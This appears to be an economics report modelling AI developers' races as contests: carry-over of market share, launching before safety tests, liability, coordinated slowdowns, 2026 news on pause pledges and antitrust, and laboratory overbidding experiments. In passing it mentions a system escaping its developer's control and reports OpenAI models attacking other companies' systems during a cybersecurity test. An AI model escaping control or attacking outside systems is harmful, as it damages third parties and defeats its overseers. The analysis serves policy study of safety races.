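Beviá and Corchón (2010), in *Endogenous Strength in Conflicts*, modelled a share contest in which doing well in the first period makes a competitor stronger in the second. Each competitor's effort is multiplied by its strength before the Tullock formula divides the market. If k is the rate of carry-over, a developer's strength in the second generation is

k × (its share in the first generation) + (1 − k)/2

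At k = 0, both developers start the second generation with equal strength. At k = 1, a developer with 60 percent of the first market starts the second generation with 60 percent of the combined strength, and it gets 60 percent of the second market if both spend the same amount.

Suppose two equal developers compete for 100 in each generation, with m = 1 and no discounting of future revenue. Each percentage point of market share gained is worth 1 now and k in the next generation. Each developer therefore spends 25(1 + k) on its first model, the same as it would in a one-off contest with a decisiveness of 1 + k. Each spends 25 on its second model.

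| Carry-over | Each developer's spending on its first model | One-off contest with the same spending | Each developer's profit over both generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 25 | m = 1 | 50 |
| Half (k = 0.5) | 37.5 | m = 1.5 | 37.5 |
| Full (k = 1) | 50 | m = 2 | 25 |

With full carry-over, the developers spend all their first-generation revenue on competing, even though customers divide the market no more steeply than before.

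Carry-over also increases the revenue a developer loses by taking a precaution. In the earlier example, two developers split a $10 billion market, and a month's delay made A's model 5 percent worse than B's. At m = 1, A lost $0.12 billion. If that share carries over fully, A loses another $0.12 billion in the next generation, even if its next model is as good as B's. If a disaster would destroy only the current generation's revenue, the smallest risk that would justify the delay rises from 2.4 to 4.9 percent. If a disaster would destroy both generations' revenue, A has more to protect, so the threshold is lower, at 1.2 percent without carry-over and 2.4 percent with it.

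The pressure is greatest when developers start level. The next table gives A an initial advantage in strength and assumes full carry-over.

| A's initial strength | A's spending on its first model | B's spending on its first model | What each would spend in a one-off contest | A's share of the first market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 60% | 51.1 | 35.1 | 24 | 69% |
| 75% | 31.7 | 14.7 | 18.8 | 87% |
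| 90% | 11.1 | 4.1 | 9 | 96% |

In a one-off contest, the two developers would spend the same amount however unequal their strengths. When market share carries over to the next model, the stronger developer spends more, which widens its lead. Beviá and Corchón call this an avalanche effect, and it disappears when carry-over is weak. The weaker developer spends less than it would in a one-off contest only if its initial strength is below about 31 percent. Above that level, the chance to be stronger next time outweighs the discouragement of being behind.

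Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, compared repeated small prizes with one large prize that takes past performance into account. Their model predicted more effort for the large prize. Their experiment confirmed this, although the difference was smaller than they expected.

### Launching before the tests are finished

Choi and colleagues apply carry-over to the timing of a launch. In their model, two companies each have a new AI system that may be unsafe, and the systems' risks are correlated because they use similar methods. Each company can launch in the first period or spend that period testing.

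A launch reveals whether the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system, which prevents further harm. Testing may miss a fault but never flags a safe system as unsafe. If both companies launch at the same time, they split the market equally. If one launches first and its system is safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other launches.

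Suppose a sole supplier of a safe system would make $10 billion a year, an unsafe system would cost its developer $100 billion, and each system has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe. Launching without testing would then lose an average of $1 billion in the first year (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100). If a year of testing would find every fault, the two companies would make the most money in total if both waited.

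Whether the companies wait depends on how much of the market the first to launch would keep. If the correlation between their risks is 0.5, there is an 85.5 percent chance that both systems are safe and the companies will compete in the second year, so keeping 65 percent of the market instead of 50 percent is worth $1.28 billion on average.

| Share kept by the first to launch | Average value of that advantage | What the companies do |
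|---|---|---|
| 55% | $0.43 billion | Both test |
| 60% | $0.86 billion | Both test or both launch |
| 65% | $1.28 billion | Both launch |

At 65 percent, the advantage is worth more than the $1 billion loss, so each company launches without testing, regardless of what it expects the other to do. Neither gets ahead, and each makes $0.5 billion less on average than if both had tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

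At 60 percent, launching alone is not worthwhile. But if its rival launches, a company can avoid being the latecomer by launching too, and its average first-year loss is only $0.5 billion because the two share the market. Both companies may therefore launch because each expects the other to, although both would prefer to wait. This case, driven by fear of missing out, considerably widens the range of conditions in which companies may launch too early.

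The fear-of-missing-out case relies on the assumption that a company with half the customers has half the liability. That is reasonable for faults that harm users, but less so for a system that could escape its developer's control, since one copy might do as much damage as a million.

Greater similarity between the companies' systems makes a race more likely. If the first to launch keeps 62 percent of the market, its advantage is worth $0.97 billion when the risks are independent and $1.08 billion when they are perfectly correlated. Correlation raises the advantage above the $1 billion loss because it makes it more likely that both systems are safe and the companies compete for the market.

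### Waiting for a rival to find out

When tests are less reliable, a company may prefer to let its rival take the risk of launching first. Suppose the two companies' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 12.5 percent chance that they are unsafe, and each company's tests catch a fault 80 percent of the time. The first to launch keeps 60 percent of the market. The table shows a company's average profit over two years.

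| | Rival launches | Rival tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company launches | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Company tests | $3.5 billion | $2.1 billion |

Each company does better by testing, whatever its rival does. If the rival launches, a company that waited learns for free whether its own system is safe. Both therefore test and make $2.1 billion each, although they would each make $2.5 billion if both launched. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. Stronger carry-over can remove it. If the first to launch kept 75 percent of the market, both would launch.

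There can be too little entry even when the risks are unrelated. A company with little to gain from being first may wait, hoping that its rival's system will fail and leave it the whole market.

In the third outcome, competition doesn't distort the companies' decisions, because they do what they would have agreed to do together. Both launch immediately if a launch is profitable on average in its first period, and both wait if the risk is high enough.

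Choi and colleagues work out when these outcomes can occur if an unsafe system costs its developer one period's profit. If the first company to launch keeps 60 percent of the market, a race to the bottom can occur when the chance that a system is unsafe is between 50 and about 55 percent. Insufficient entry can occur between about 55 and 73 percent, and neither company launches early above about 73 percent. Within each range, the outcome also depends on how good the tests are and how closely the risks are correlated. These percentages are high only because liability is low in this case. The boundaries assume that companies avoid the fear-of-missing-out outcome when a better one is available.

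"Insufficient" here means insufficient for the companies' joint profit. If an accident would harm outsiders enough, society is better off when both companies wait. In the example with 80 percent reliable tests, suppose a safe system also brings consumers benefits worth $30 billion a year. Waiting is then better for society if an unsafe system would do more than about $440 billion of harm.

### What liability can and cannot fix

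Making a company pay for all the harm it causes would make it too cautious in this model, because it does not receive all the benefits of a safe system. Choi and colleagues find that liability should equal

total harm / (1 + consumers' benefit per dollar of profit)

If consumers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, a company should pay a quarter of the harm. An accident that cost society $400 billion would then cost the company $100 billion, as in the first example.

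This level of liability makes the companies' joint interest match society's, but each can still gain by launching before the other. If tests are perfect and the first to launch gets a 65 percent share, both companies are sure to wait only if liability rises to about $116 billion, which few companies could pay.

Choi and colleagues recommend weakening the first mover's advantage, for example by supporting models that anyone can download and run. They also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data so that fewer systems share the same faults. Since governments may have little control over either, they see a case for regulating early launches directly. Their model leaves out how much companies spend on making systems safer, and it assumes that withdrawing a system ends the damage. If the damage continued after withdrawal, launching a system to find out whether it is safe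 would be much less attractive.

### Why a lead can calm a race

A contest over many generations of models can become less intense once one developer is ahead. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader in a race with uncertain progress puts in more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage patent race.

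Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, explains the reason by working backwards from the end of a race. Suppose the first developer to win two generations gets a prize of 100, and each generation is a lottery contest with m = 1. If each developer has won once, the winner of the next generation gets the prize, so each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25.

Suppose A has won once and B has not. A gets 100 if it wins again and a level contest worth 25 if it loses, so winning is worth 75 to A. B gets the level contest if it wins and nothing if it loses, so winning is worth 25 to B. A therefore spends more and has a 75 percent chance of winning.

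| Position | A's spending | B's spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has won | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| A has won once | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| Each has won once | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Economists call B's reaction the discouragement effect. B knows that catching up would only lead to another expensive contest. The same effect makes contests between evenly matched developers fiercer, because the winner can expect a weaker opponent afterwards.

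If the bigger spender always wins each generation, B gives up after a single defeat. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the eventual winner of a race often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. A developer with a lasting lead could therefore have time for long safety tests, but it would have little time for them while competing to gain that lead.

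Discouragement is weaker in a share contest, where the follower earns revenue in every generation.

### When the lead keeps changing

A follower may also keep competing if it can leap ahead. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, it needs some hope of becoming the favourite to stay in the race. If the leader can guarantee that it stays ahead until the end, the follower should drop out, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

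In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared contests in which leads last with contests in which leads are fragile. In a tug-of-war, a competitor takes the prize by getting a set number of wins ahead, and each defeat cancels one win. Total spending stays at least a fixed fraction below the value of the prize, however large the required lead, because the follower eventually becomes discouraged. If the prize instead goes to the first competitor to win a set number of times in a row, one defeat erases the whole lead. As the required streak gets longer, total spending approaches the value of the prize.

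Deng and colleagues found similarly high spending when changes in technology repeatedly give a challenger the chance to replace the incumbent. Their example is Nokia, whose strength in ordinary mobile phones did not protect it when smartphones arrived. A new way of training models could displace a leading AI developer in the same way.

Leapfrogging therefore keeps competition from easing as it does after one developer takes a decisive lead, but it also reduces the revenue a developer loses from each delay. Suppose A delays one model by a month, as in the earlier example, and its next four models are as good as B's. The table shows A's total lost revenue over five generations, each worth $10 billion.

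| Carry-over | m = 1 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.12 billion | $0.61 billion |
| Half | $0.24 billion | $1.18 billion |
| Full | $0.61 billion | $3.03 billion |

Without carry-over, A loses revenue in only one generation and starts level in the next. With full carry-over, it loses the same amount five times, so a delay at m = 1 costs as much as it would in a market with m = 5 and no carry-over. Someone who looks only at customers' immediate response to a better model could therefore greatly underestimate the pressure on a developer to release early.

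## Whether rivals who keep meeting can restrain each other

Developers that compete over many generations of models can respond to one another. A developer that slows down still earns revenue from the customers it keeps, and it can speed up again if its rival does not slow down. Carry-over gives each developer more to gain from a burst of effort, but repeated competition lets its rival retaliate.

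### Threatening a return to full effort

In the earlier one-off contest, where two developers compete with V = 100 and m = 1, each developer spends 25 and makes a profit of 25. Each would make about 50 if both spent almost nothing.

Suppose the contest takes place every year, and A and B agree to spend almost nothing. Each threatens to go back to spending 25 a year for good if the other breaks the agreement. A developer that breaks it can take nearly the whole market with a small budget, so it makes about 100 this year instead of 50, and 25 a year after that. If a dollar of next year's profit is worth δ dollars today, keeping the agreement pays when

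50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 25δ/(1 − δ)

so δ must be at least two thirds.

Developers need less patience to sustain a milder agreement. If both halve their spending to 12.5, each makes 37.5. A developer that cheats can make at most 41.8 for one year, by spending 22.9, so the agreement holds if δ is at least 0.26. The table shows how much a dollar of next year's profit must be worth today to sustain each agreement.

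| Developers | To halve their spending | To spend almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 cents | 67 cents |
| 3 | 34 cents | 75 cents |
| 5 | 46 cents | 83 cents |
| 10 | 63 cents | 91 cents |

The last column follows the formula n/(n + 1). Restraint gets harder with more developers because each earns a smaller share by holding back, while one that cheats can still take almost everything.

A steeper contest is slightly easier to restrain. Steep rewards increase the pressure in any one year, but they also make the threat of a return to full effort harsher. With two developers and m = 2, that return would leave both with no profit, so the thresholds fall to 22 and 50 cents.

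Interest rates alone would rarely push δ below these thresholds, but slow detection or an early end to the contest could. If developers discount profit by 10 percent a year and cheating can go unnoticed for four years, two developers cannot sustain an agreement to spend almost nothing. At the same discount rate, if cheating is noticed within a year but the contest has an even chance of ending each year, δ is 0.45. Two developers could still sustain an agreement to halve their spending, but not an agreement to stop spending.

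Even patient developers may fail to restrain each other, since spending 25 every year is still an equilibrium. Customers may not welcome restraint, because developers that agree to spend less on research will probably sell worse models.

### When one prize ends the contest

Threats of punishment stop working if a final prize ends the competition. In the last round, nobody can punish a cheat later, so both developers compete at full effort. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start. An uncertain end date avoids this if the contest is likely enough to continue.

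Uncertainty does not help if a developer can end the contest by cheating. At δ = 0.9, an agreement to spend almost nothing is worth 500 to each developer, equal to five years of the whole market's revenue. If one developer could break the agreement and win a permanent prize worth more than that, its rival would have no threat large enough to stop it.

A developer has less reason to stop improving its models in a winner-take-all race, where an unfinished project earns nothing, than in a share contest, where it can keep selling the ones it has.

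### How far two developers go before stopping

Developers have a stronger reason for restraint if going further could destroy the whole industry. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied two companies that each advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they decide to stop for good, and each sees immediately when the other stops. The risk of a disaster, which would end all profits, depends on the more advanced company's technology. This risk comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it disappears once both companies have stopped.

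Their leading example is a share contest in the difference form. If A and B have capabilities of x_A and x_B, A earns profit at a rate proportional to

e^(b·x_A) × e^(m·x_A) / (e^(m·x_A) + e^(m·x_B))

The first term is the prize, which grows with A's own capability at rate b, and the rest is A's market share. When A and B are equally capable, a little more capability raises A's profit at a proportional rate of b + m/2. If A expects B to stand still, it should keep increasing its capability as long as that rate exceeds the disaster rate.

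B advances too, so neither developer gains the market share that m/2 represents. If they could commit to stopping together, they would ignore m/2 and stop as soon as the disaster rate reached b. Competition can keep them going longer, but Fudenberg and Koh proved that they never continue past the point where the disaster rate reaches b + m/2. At that point, a developer whose rival has stopped would want to stop too, so each knows that its own stop will end the race, and neither gains by going on.

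The technology always advances at least as far as a developer would take it if its rival had never started, because the last developer to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a developer in that position.

The table uses one of the paper's examples, with time in years. b is 0.3, and the disaster rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows continuously at 40 percent a year.

| Decisiveness | Earliest end of development | Latest end of development | Chance of disaster by the latest end |
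|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 1.0 years | 1.0 years | 22% |
| m = 0.5 | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 58% |
| m = 1 | 1.9 years | 3.5 years | 78% |
| m = 2 | 1.6 years | 4.7 years | 94% |

In every row, developers choosing together would stop after one year. As m rises, the upper bound keeps rising, because pulling slightly ahead from a tie is worth more. The lower bound rises at first, then falls because, in a steep contest, a developer far ahead of its rival already has almost every customer and gains little by going further.

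The point between these bounds at which development ends depends on which equilibrium the developers reach. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculated, both developers stop together at the upper bound when m is moderate. When m is above about 1.8, one developer stops early and the other continues alone, but stops before the upper bound.

The upper bound also applies to more than two companies. With n evenly matched developers, m/2 becomes m(n − 1)/n, so each additional rival raises the bound.

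### Slow news and distrust

A developer that stops takes a risk if its rival might not find out for some time, because until then the rival keeps gaining customers and the danger continues.

In another of the paper's examples, a developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25 percent a year. The disaster rate is 1 a year (a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year), and the discount rate is 10 percent. Each developer can expect future profits worth ten times its current annual profit if both stop immediately, but only 1.2 times if they never stop. Even so, never stopping is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other developer.

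With faster news, the developers always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh proved that if news is fast enough, the average overshoot past the upper bound is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. Few AI developers could hide a halt for 15 years, so slow news alone does little damage in this example.

Distrust does more. Suppose each developer thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop, and news takes two years on average. The outcome then depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational:

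- **Below about 9 percent:** both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- **Between about 9 and 17 percent:** rational developers may stop together immediately or race for ever.
- **Above about 17 percent:** stopping first can be worthwhile, and two rational developers probably stop. At even odds, the chance that they race for ever is at most 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because a race this dangerous is worth very little. If the disaster rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the middle range would disappear, and developers would race unless each thought the other was at least 38 percent likely to be rational.

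Faster news can make distrust worse. A developer that plans to stop at an agreed time can instead wait for proof that its rival has stopped, and it loses little by waiting if news arrives quickly. In the original example, suppose each developer thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. They can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years, but not if it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years. If news takes less than 7 months, a developer that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough to make stopping worthwhile.

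All these results assume that stopping removes the danger. If existing systems remained dangerous after developers stopped, a severe but constant risk would not end the race, because stopping would not reduce that risk. The upper bound also assumes that stopping is permanent. If developers could restart, the threat of restarting might lead them to stop earlier or to keep racing past the bound.

### Pausing while safety catches up

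In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can pause and resume AI development. Each can develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research raises a threshold at a constant, slower speed. Capabilities below the threshold are safe. If the leading company goes above it, both companies face a risk of disaster until the threshold catches up, even if development pauses.

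A company races if it always develops at top speed, and paces if it stays level with the safety threshold. If one company is ahead, it slows down or waits until the other catches up, and then both pace. Both may race instead if they are already so far above the threshold that they would lose too much by waiting.

Profit rises at a rate α with a company's own capability and falls at a rate β with its rival's. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If the disaster rate is the same everywhere above the threshold, the possible outcomes are:

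| Disaster rate above the threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

When the risk is low, both companies prefer racing together to pacing together, so no promise to pace can last. In the middle range, both prefer pacing together, but neither gains by slowing alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, while the rival never slows, ends up with 1.5 percent less than if it had raced. When the risk is high, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival always races.

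Near a tie, the share contest from *Racing to Ruin* has the same form, with α = b + m/2 and β = m/2. Pacing becomes possible above the first boundary, (1 − g)b, and racing remains an equilibrium up to the second, (1 − g)(b + m/2). Only the second boundary depends on decisiveness, m, so greater decisiveness does not affect whether pacing is possible, but it widens the range in which developers may race anyway. If b = 0.3 and safety advances at half of top speed, pacing is possible once the risk above the threshold exceeds 14 percent a year. Racing remains an equilibrium up to a risk of 24 percent at m = 0.5, 33 percent at m = 1 and 48 percent at m = 2.

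Faster safety progress and more patience both make pacing easier. The companies in the model care only about their own profits, and pacing would also be easier if they cared about anyone else's losses. But if risk grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

In the middle range, companies can also sustain pacing by threatening, as in the repeated contest, to race forever if either stops pacing. The threat works whenever both prefer pacing together to racing together. However, the most profitable arrangement is not always the safest, because under some conditions both would earn more by taking turns going above the threshold.

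### Progress behind closed doors

AI developers use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not see a burst of progress until later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and assumes that profit and danger start only at deployment. A company that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing afterwards.

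Pacing is impossible when the risk is low, however short the delay, and can survive any delay when the risk is high. At risks in between, it survives only up to a certain delay, which depends on how much a lead is worth. Take the earlier values of b and g, a risk of 18 percent a year and a discount rate of 40 percent, which has to be high because profits grow so quickly in the model. The longest delay is then about 23 months at m = 0.5, 10 months at m = 1 and 5 months at m = 2. Developers in a steep contest therefore need to know much more about each other's unreleased models.

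The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay. The evaluators would need to measure capability reliably, and someone would have to judge where the safety threshold lies. In the model, both companies know the threshold exactly.

### Promises to slow down if others do

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In a joint session with Hassabis, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wished the world had five to ten years to prepare for AI that can match people at everything.

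*Racing to Ruin* quotes Amodei's remark that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach. The World Economic Forum's transcript shows Amodei was talking about "geopolitical adversaries". If the United States stopped selling them chips, Amodei said, the remaining competition would be with Hassabis, and Amodei was "very confident" that the two could work it out. The remark is therefore poor evidence that American developers cannot restrain each other.

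Calls for restraint grew after OpenAI's models attacked other companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

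In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is to give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for its rivals. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call to slow down, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026).

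According to Lawfare, one leading developer has said it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. An older promise in OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

The value of a promise to slow down depends on how much danger developers believe they face. If each would rather have both race than both slow down, the promise is easy to make and will not last. If each would rather have both slow down but fears that the other will race, public promises could help them coordinate on slowing down, especially if evaluators can confirm that they are keeping their promises.

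Rivals' willingness to slow down also depends on the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slower one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader waits for its rival to catch up before the two coordinate their pace. An agreement that slowed every developer equally would instead preserve Anthropic's lead, giving its rivals less reason to accept.

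Antitrust law is another obstacle. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Four consumers cite both statements in a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow development. AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for an exemption, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

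In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies can restrain each other without a contract, since each only has to see what the other does and respond. But the consumers based their case on the companies' public statements, so a developer may now take a legal risk just by announcing that it would slow down if its rivals did.

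## What people do in contest experiments

The calculations so far assume that competitors work out their best choice and care only about profit. In laboratory contests, people usually spend more than such competitors would. They also spend more on a lottery for the whole prize than on a contest for a share of it, although the two have the same equilibrium.

### Three contests for the same prize

Cason and colleagues tested their model in an experiment with 144 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each student played 20 rounds of a winner-take-all contest, 20 of a lottery contest and 20 of a share contest, in an order that varied between sessions. In each round, a computer paired the students at random and gave each of them 100 francs, worth $2.50.

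The students competed for another 100 francs by choosing an effort between 0 and 100. As in the model, effort cost its square divided by 100, and a random number changed each student's performance by up to 50 percent in half the sessions and up to 100 percent in the rest. After each round, students saw both efforts, both random numbers and their earnings. Six of the 60 rounds counted for pay. The students earned $24.50 on average for about 90 minutes, including some short tasks at the end.

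In the table, average spending is 50 francs (each student's average share of the prize money) minus average profit.

| Contest | Predicted effort | Average effort | Predicted spending | Average spending | Standard deviation of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all, less luck | 70.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 47.1 |
| Lottery, less luck | 34.6 | 51.3 | 12.0 | 30.3 | 49.7 |
| Share, less luck | 34.6 | 45.2 | 12.0 | 22.9 | 16.5 |
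| Winner-take-all, more luck | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Lottery, more luck | 31.1 | 46.1 | 9.7 | 24.2 | 49.5 |
| Share, more luck | 31.1 | 42.4 | 9.7 | 21.1 | 27.2 |

People put in 13 percent more effort in the lottery than in the share contest when luck mattered less, and 9 percent more when luck mattered more. Because costs rise with the square of effort, spending differed more, by 32 and 15 percent. The significance tests imply that average effort was higher in the lottery in all twelve sessions.

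These results separate the effect of a steep reward from the effect of an indivisible prize. The winner-take-all and lottery contests both have one winner, but the lottery rewards higher spending much less steeply. When luck played a smaller part, moving from winner-take-all to the lottery cut spending by 13 francs, though theory predicted a cut of 38. Dividing the prize cut spending by another 7 francs, though theory predicted no change.

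Part of the shortfall may come from the design. Cason and colleagues suggest that students may have favoured the middle of the range, an effort of 50. That would lower effort in the winner-take-all contest and raise it in the other two, making steepness look less important than it is. This tendency would not explain the gap between the lottery and the share contest, because both had the same range and predicted effort.

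Students kept more of the money when they shared the prize. In the version where luck mattered less, average profit was 27 francs in the share contest, 20 in the lottery and 7 in the winner-take-all contest. Profits were also far more equal in the share contest, especially in that version.

### Choosing whether to compete

Students in that experiment had to take part in every contest, but Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, let 69 students decide whether to compete. The students added up sets of five two-digit numbers by hand for five minutes at a time. They could take 40 cents for each correct answer or enter a contest with a $20 prize against the recorded scores of three earlier students. Some contests gave the whole prize to the best score, and others divided it in proportion to correct answers.

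Before choosing, each student saw how many answers the three opponents had got right when working for a fixed payment per answer. Some groups of opponents included a "superstar" with one of the highest scores.

| Opponents | Students entering winner-take-all | Students entering the share contest |
|---|---|---|
| Group with a superstar | 7% | 51% |
| Stronger group without a superstar | 25% | 43% |
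| Weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| All groups | 41% | 62% |

Students entered the share contest 129 times and the winner-take-all contest 85 times, out of 207 opportunities for each. They solved 1,509 problems in the share contest, 40 percent more than the 1,077 they solved in the winner-take-all contest. The difference came from the number of entrants, since the type of contest had no significant effect on how well an individual performed.

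The share contest mostly redirected work rather than increasing it. The totals, including answers from students who chose the fixed payment, were 2,580 and 2,517, a difference of only 2.5 percent. If AI developers behaved similarly, sharing the market would keep weaker companies working on general-purpose models when they would otherwise do something else. Whether that is dangerous depends on how the companies' risks combine.

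Students also entered too often. In 36 percent of their entries, they could have expected to earn more from the fixed payment, while only 8.5 percent of their decisions to stay out were mistakes. Because the opponents were recordings, entering never reduced another person's earnings. In a real market, a new developer takes customers from its rivals, so entry would become less attractive as more companies joined.

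### How much people overspend

Overbidding means spending more than the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of lottery contests and found significant overbidding in 28. The median excess was 72 percent, and the significant results ranged from 10 to 256 percent. In several studies, participants lost money on average.

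The median is a poor guide to a contest between two rivals, because overbidding grows with the number of players. Sheremeta's regression predicts overbidding of about 22 percent for two players who face new opponents each round and whose budgets equal the prize. Sheremeta also describes an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which overbidding was 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. The nine players together spent almost three times the value of the prize, compared with 89 percent of it in equilibrium.

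Theory is better at predicting what raises or lowers spending than at predicting its level. Sheremeta (2018) concluded in *Experimental Research on Contests* that most predictions about what raises or lowers spending hold up in the laboratory, despite overbidding. For example, larger prizes draw more effort, and strong opponents discourage weaker players. People do not overspend in every kind of contest, since average effort in rank-order tournaments is usually close to the predicted level.

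### Why people overspend

Mistakes explain some of the pattern. A person who did not understand the contest at all might bid any amount within their budget. In Sheremeta's contests for 120 francs, random bids would average 30 francs for players with 60 to spend and 20 for players with 40. Each group's actual average was close to its figure, although the equilibrium bid was the same for both budgets.

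Mistakes also help explain why overbidding rises with the number of players. The equilibrium bid falls as rivals join, but the average random bid stays the same. The two studies in Sheremeta's review that found no significant overbidding both capped bids well below the value of the prize, which left less room for large errors.

Sheremeta warns that people with larger budgets may spend more simply because they are richer. The choices also cannot be entirely random, because students who made more effort in one of Cason and colleagues' contests tended to make more in the others (correlations of 0.45 to 0.50).

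Misreading a rival's plans is a less likely cause of overbidding. With two players and m = 1, a player's best reply never exceeds the equilibrium amount, whatever the rival spends. Sheremeta notes that people still overbid in experiments where they see their opponent's bid before choosing their own.

Some people may enjoy winning for its own sake. At the end of their 2020 experiment, Cason and colleagues offered students a contest with a prize of zero. Effort still cost money, and the only reward was learning that they had won. About 58 percent of students made some effort, although two fifths of them chose an effort of 10 or less. The 15 students who chose more than 60 had also made about 9 units more effort than the others in each of the three paid contests.

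A student who bids for a prize worth nothing may want to win, but may also be confused. For the pleasure of winning to explain overbidding on its own, it would have to be large. With two players and m = 1, each player spends a quarter of what winning is worth to them, so overbidding by 30 percent would imply that the pleasure of winning is worth 30 percent of the prize.

People may also care about doing better than their rival. If each of two players counted every franc the other earned as a loss of 0.3 francs, both would again spend 30 percent more, whether in a lottery or a share contest. Spite could therefore explain overbidding in both kinds of contest, but not the difference between them.

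Cason and colleagues measured this motive by having students choose between pairs of payments, one to themselves and one to another student. When their own payment was $2 either way, 15 percent gave the other student $1 instead of $2, and 42 percent gave $2 instead of $4. Neither a dislike of being behind nor a dislike of being ahead significantly predicted effort in their regressions. However, they also cite an experiment in which spiteful people competed more aggressively, so the wider evidence is mixed.

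People who misjudge their odds spend more only if they overestimate how much extra spending improves their chances. A player who overestimates their chances by ten percentage points, whatever they spend, has no reason to spend more. Suppose each player thinks one of their own francs counts as much as 1.5 of a rival's, in a contest with m = 1 and a prize of 100. Two players would each spend 24, slightly less than the usual 25. Ten players would each spend 12.2 instead of the usual 9, for a total of 122.

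*Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows mathematically that overconfidence can push total spending above the value of the prize. Overconfidence also increases the number of entrants, which is consistent with the students' excessive entry.

Several of these causes probably act at once. Sheremeta's *Impulsive Behavior in Competition* tested mistakes, biases, the desire to win and concern for relative earnings in one experiment. It found support for all of them, but impulsiveness was the most important factor.

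### What changes when people share the prize

Cason and colleagues' students made more effort in the lottery than in the share contest, even though most of them were risk-averse, which in theory should have reduced their effort in the lottery. Risk-averse students did make less effort than the others, by 5.7 units in the lottery and 3.2 in the share contest.

A share contest has no single winner, so the wish to win may matter less. In Cason and colleagues' regressions, a student who made an effort of 50 for the worthless prize would make about 6.5 units more effort in the lottery than a student who made no effort for that prize. In the share contest, the gap would be about 3.5 units. The estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the two contests could be due to chance.

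People may also learn more easily in a share contest than in a lottery, because their return depends directly on their effort. In a lottery, a sensible bid often loses and a foolish one sometimes wins. The random numbers in Cason and colleagues' experiment made the link between effort and return harder to see. This might explain why effort in their share contest was 31 to 36 percent above equilibrium, when several earlier experiments without added luck had found it close to equilibrium.

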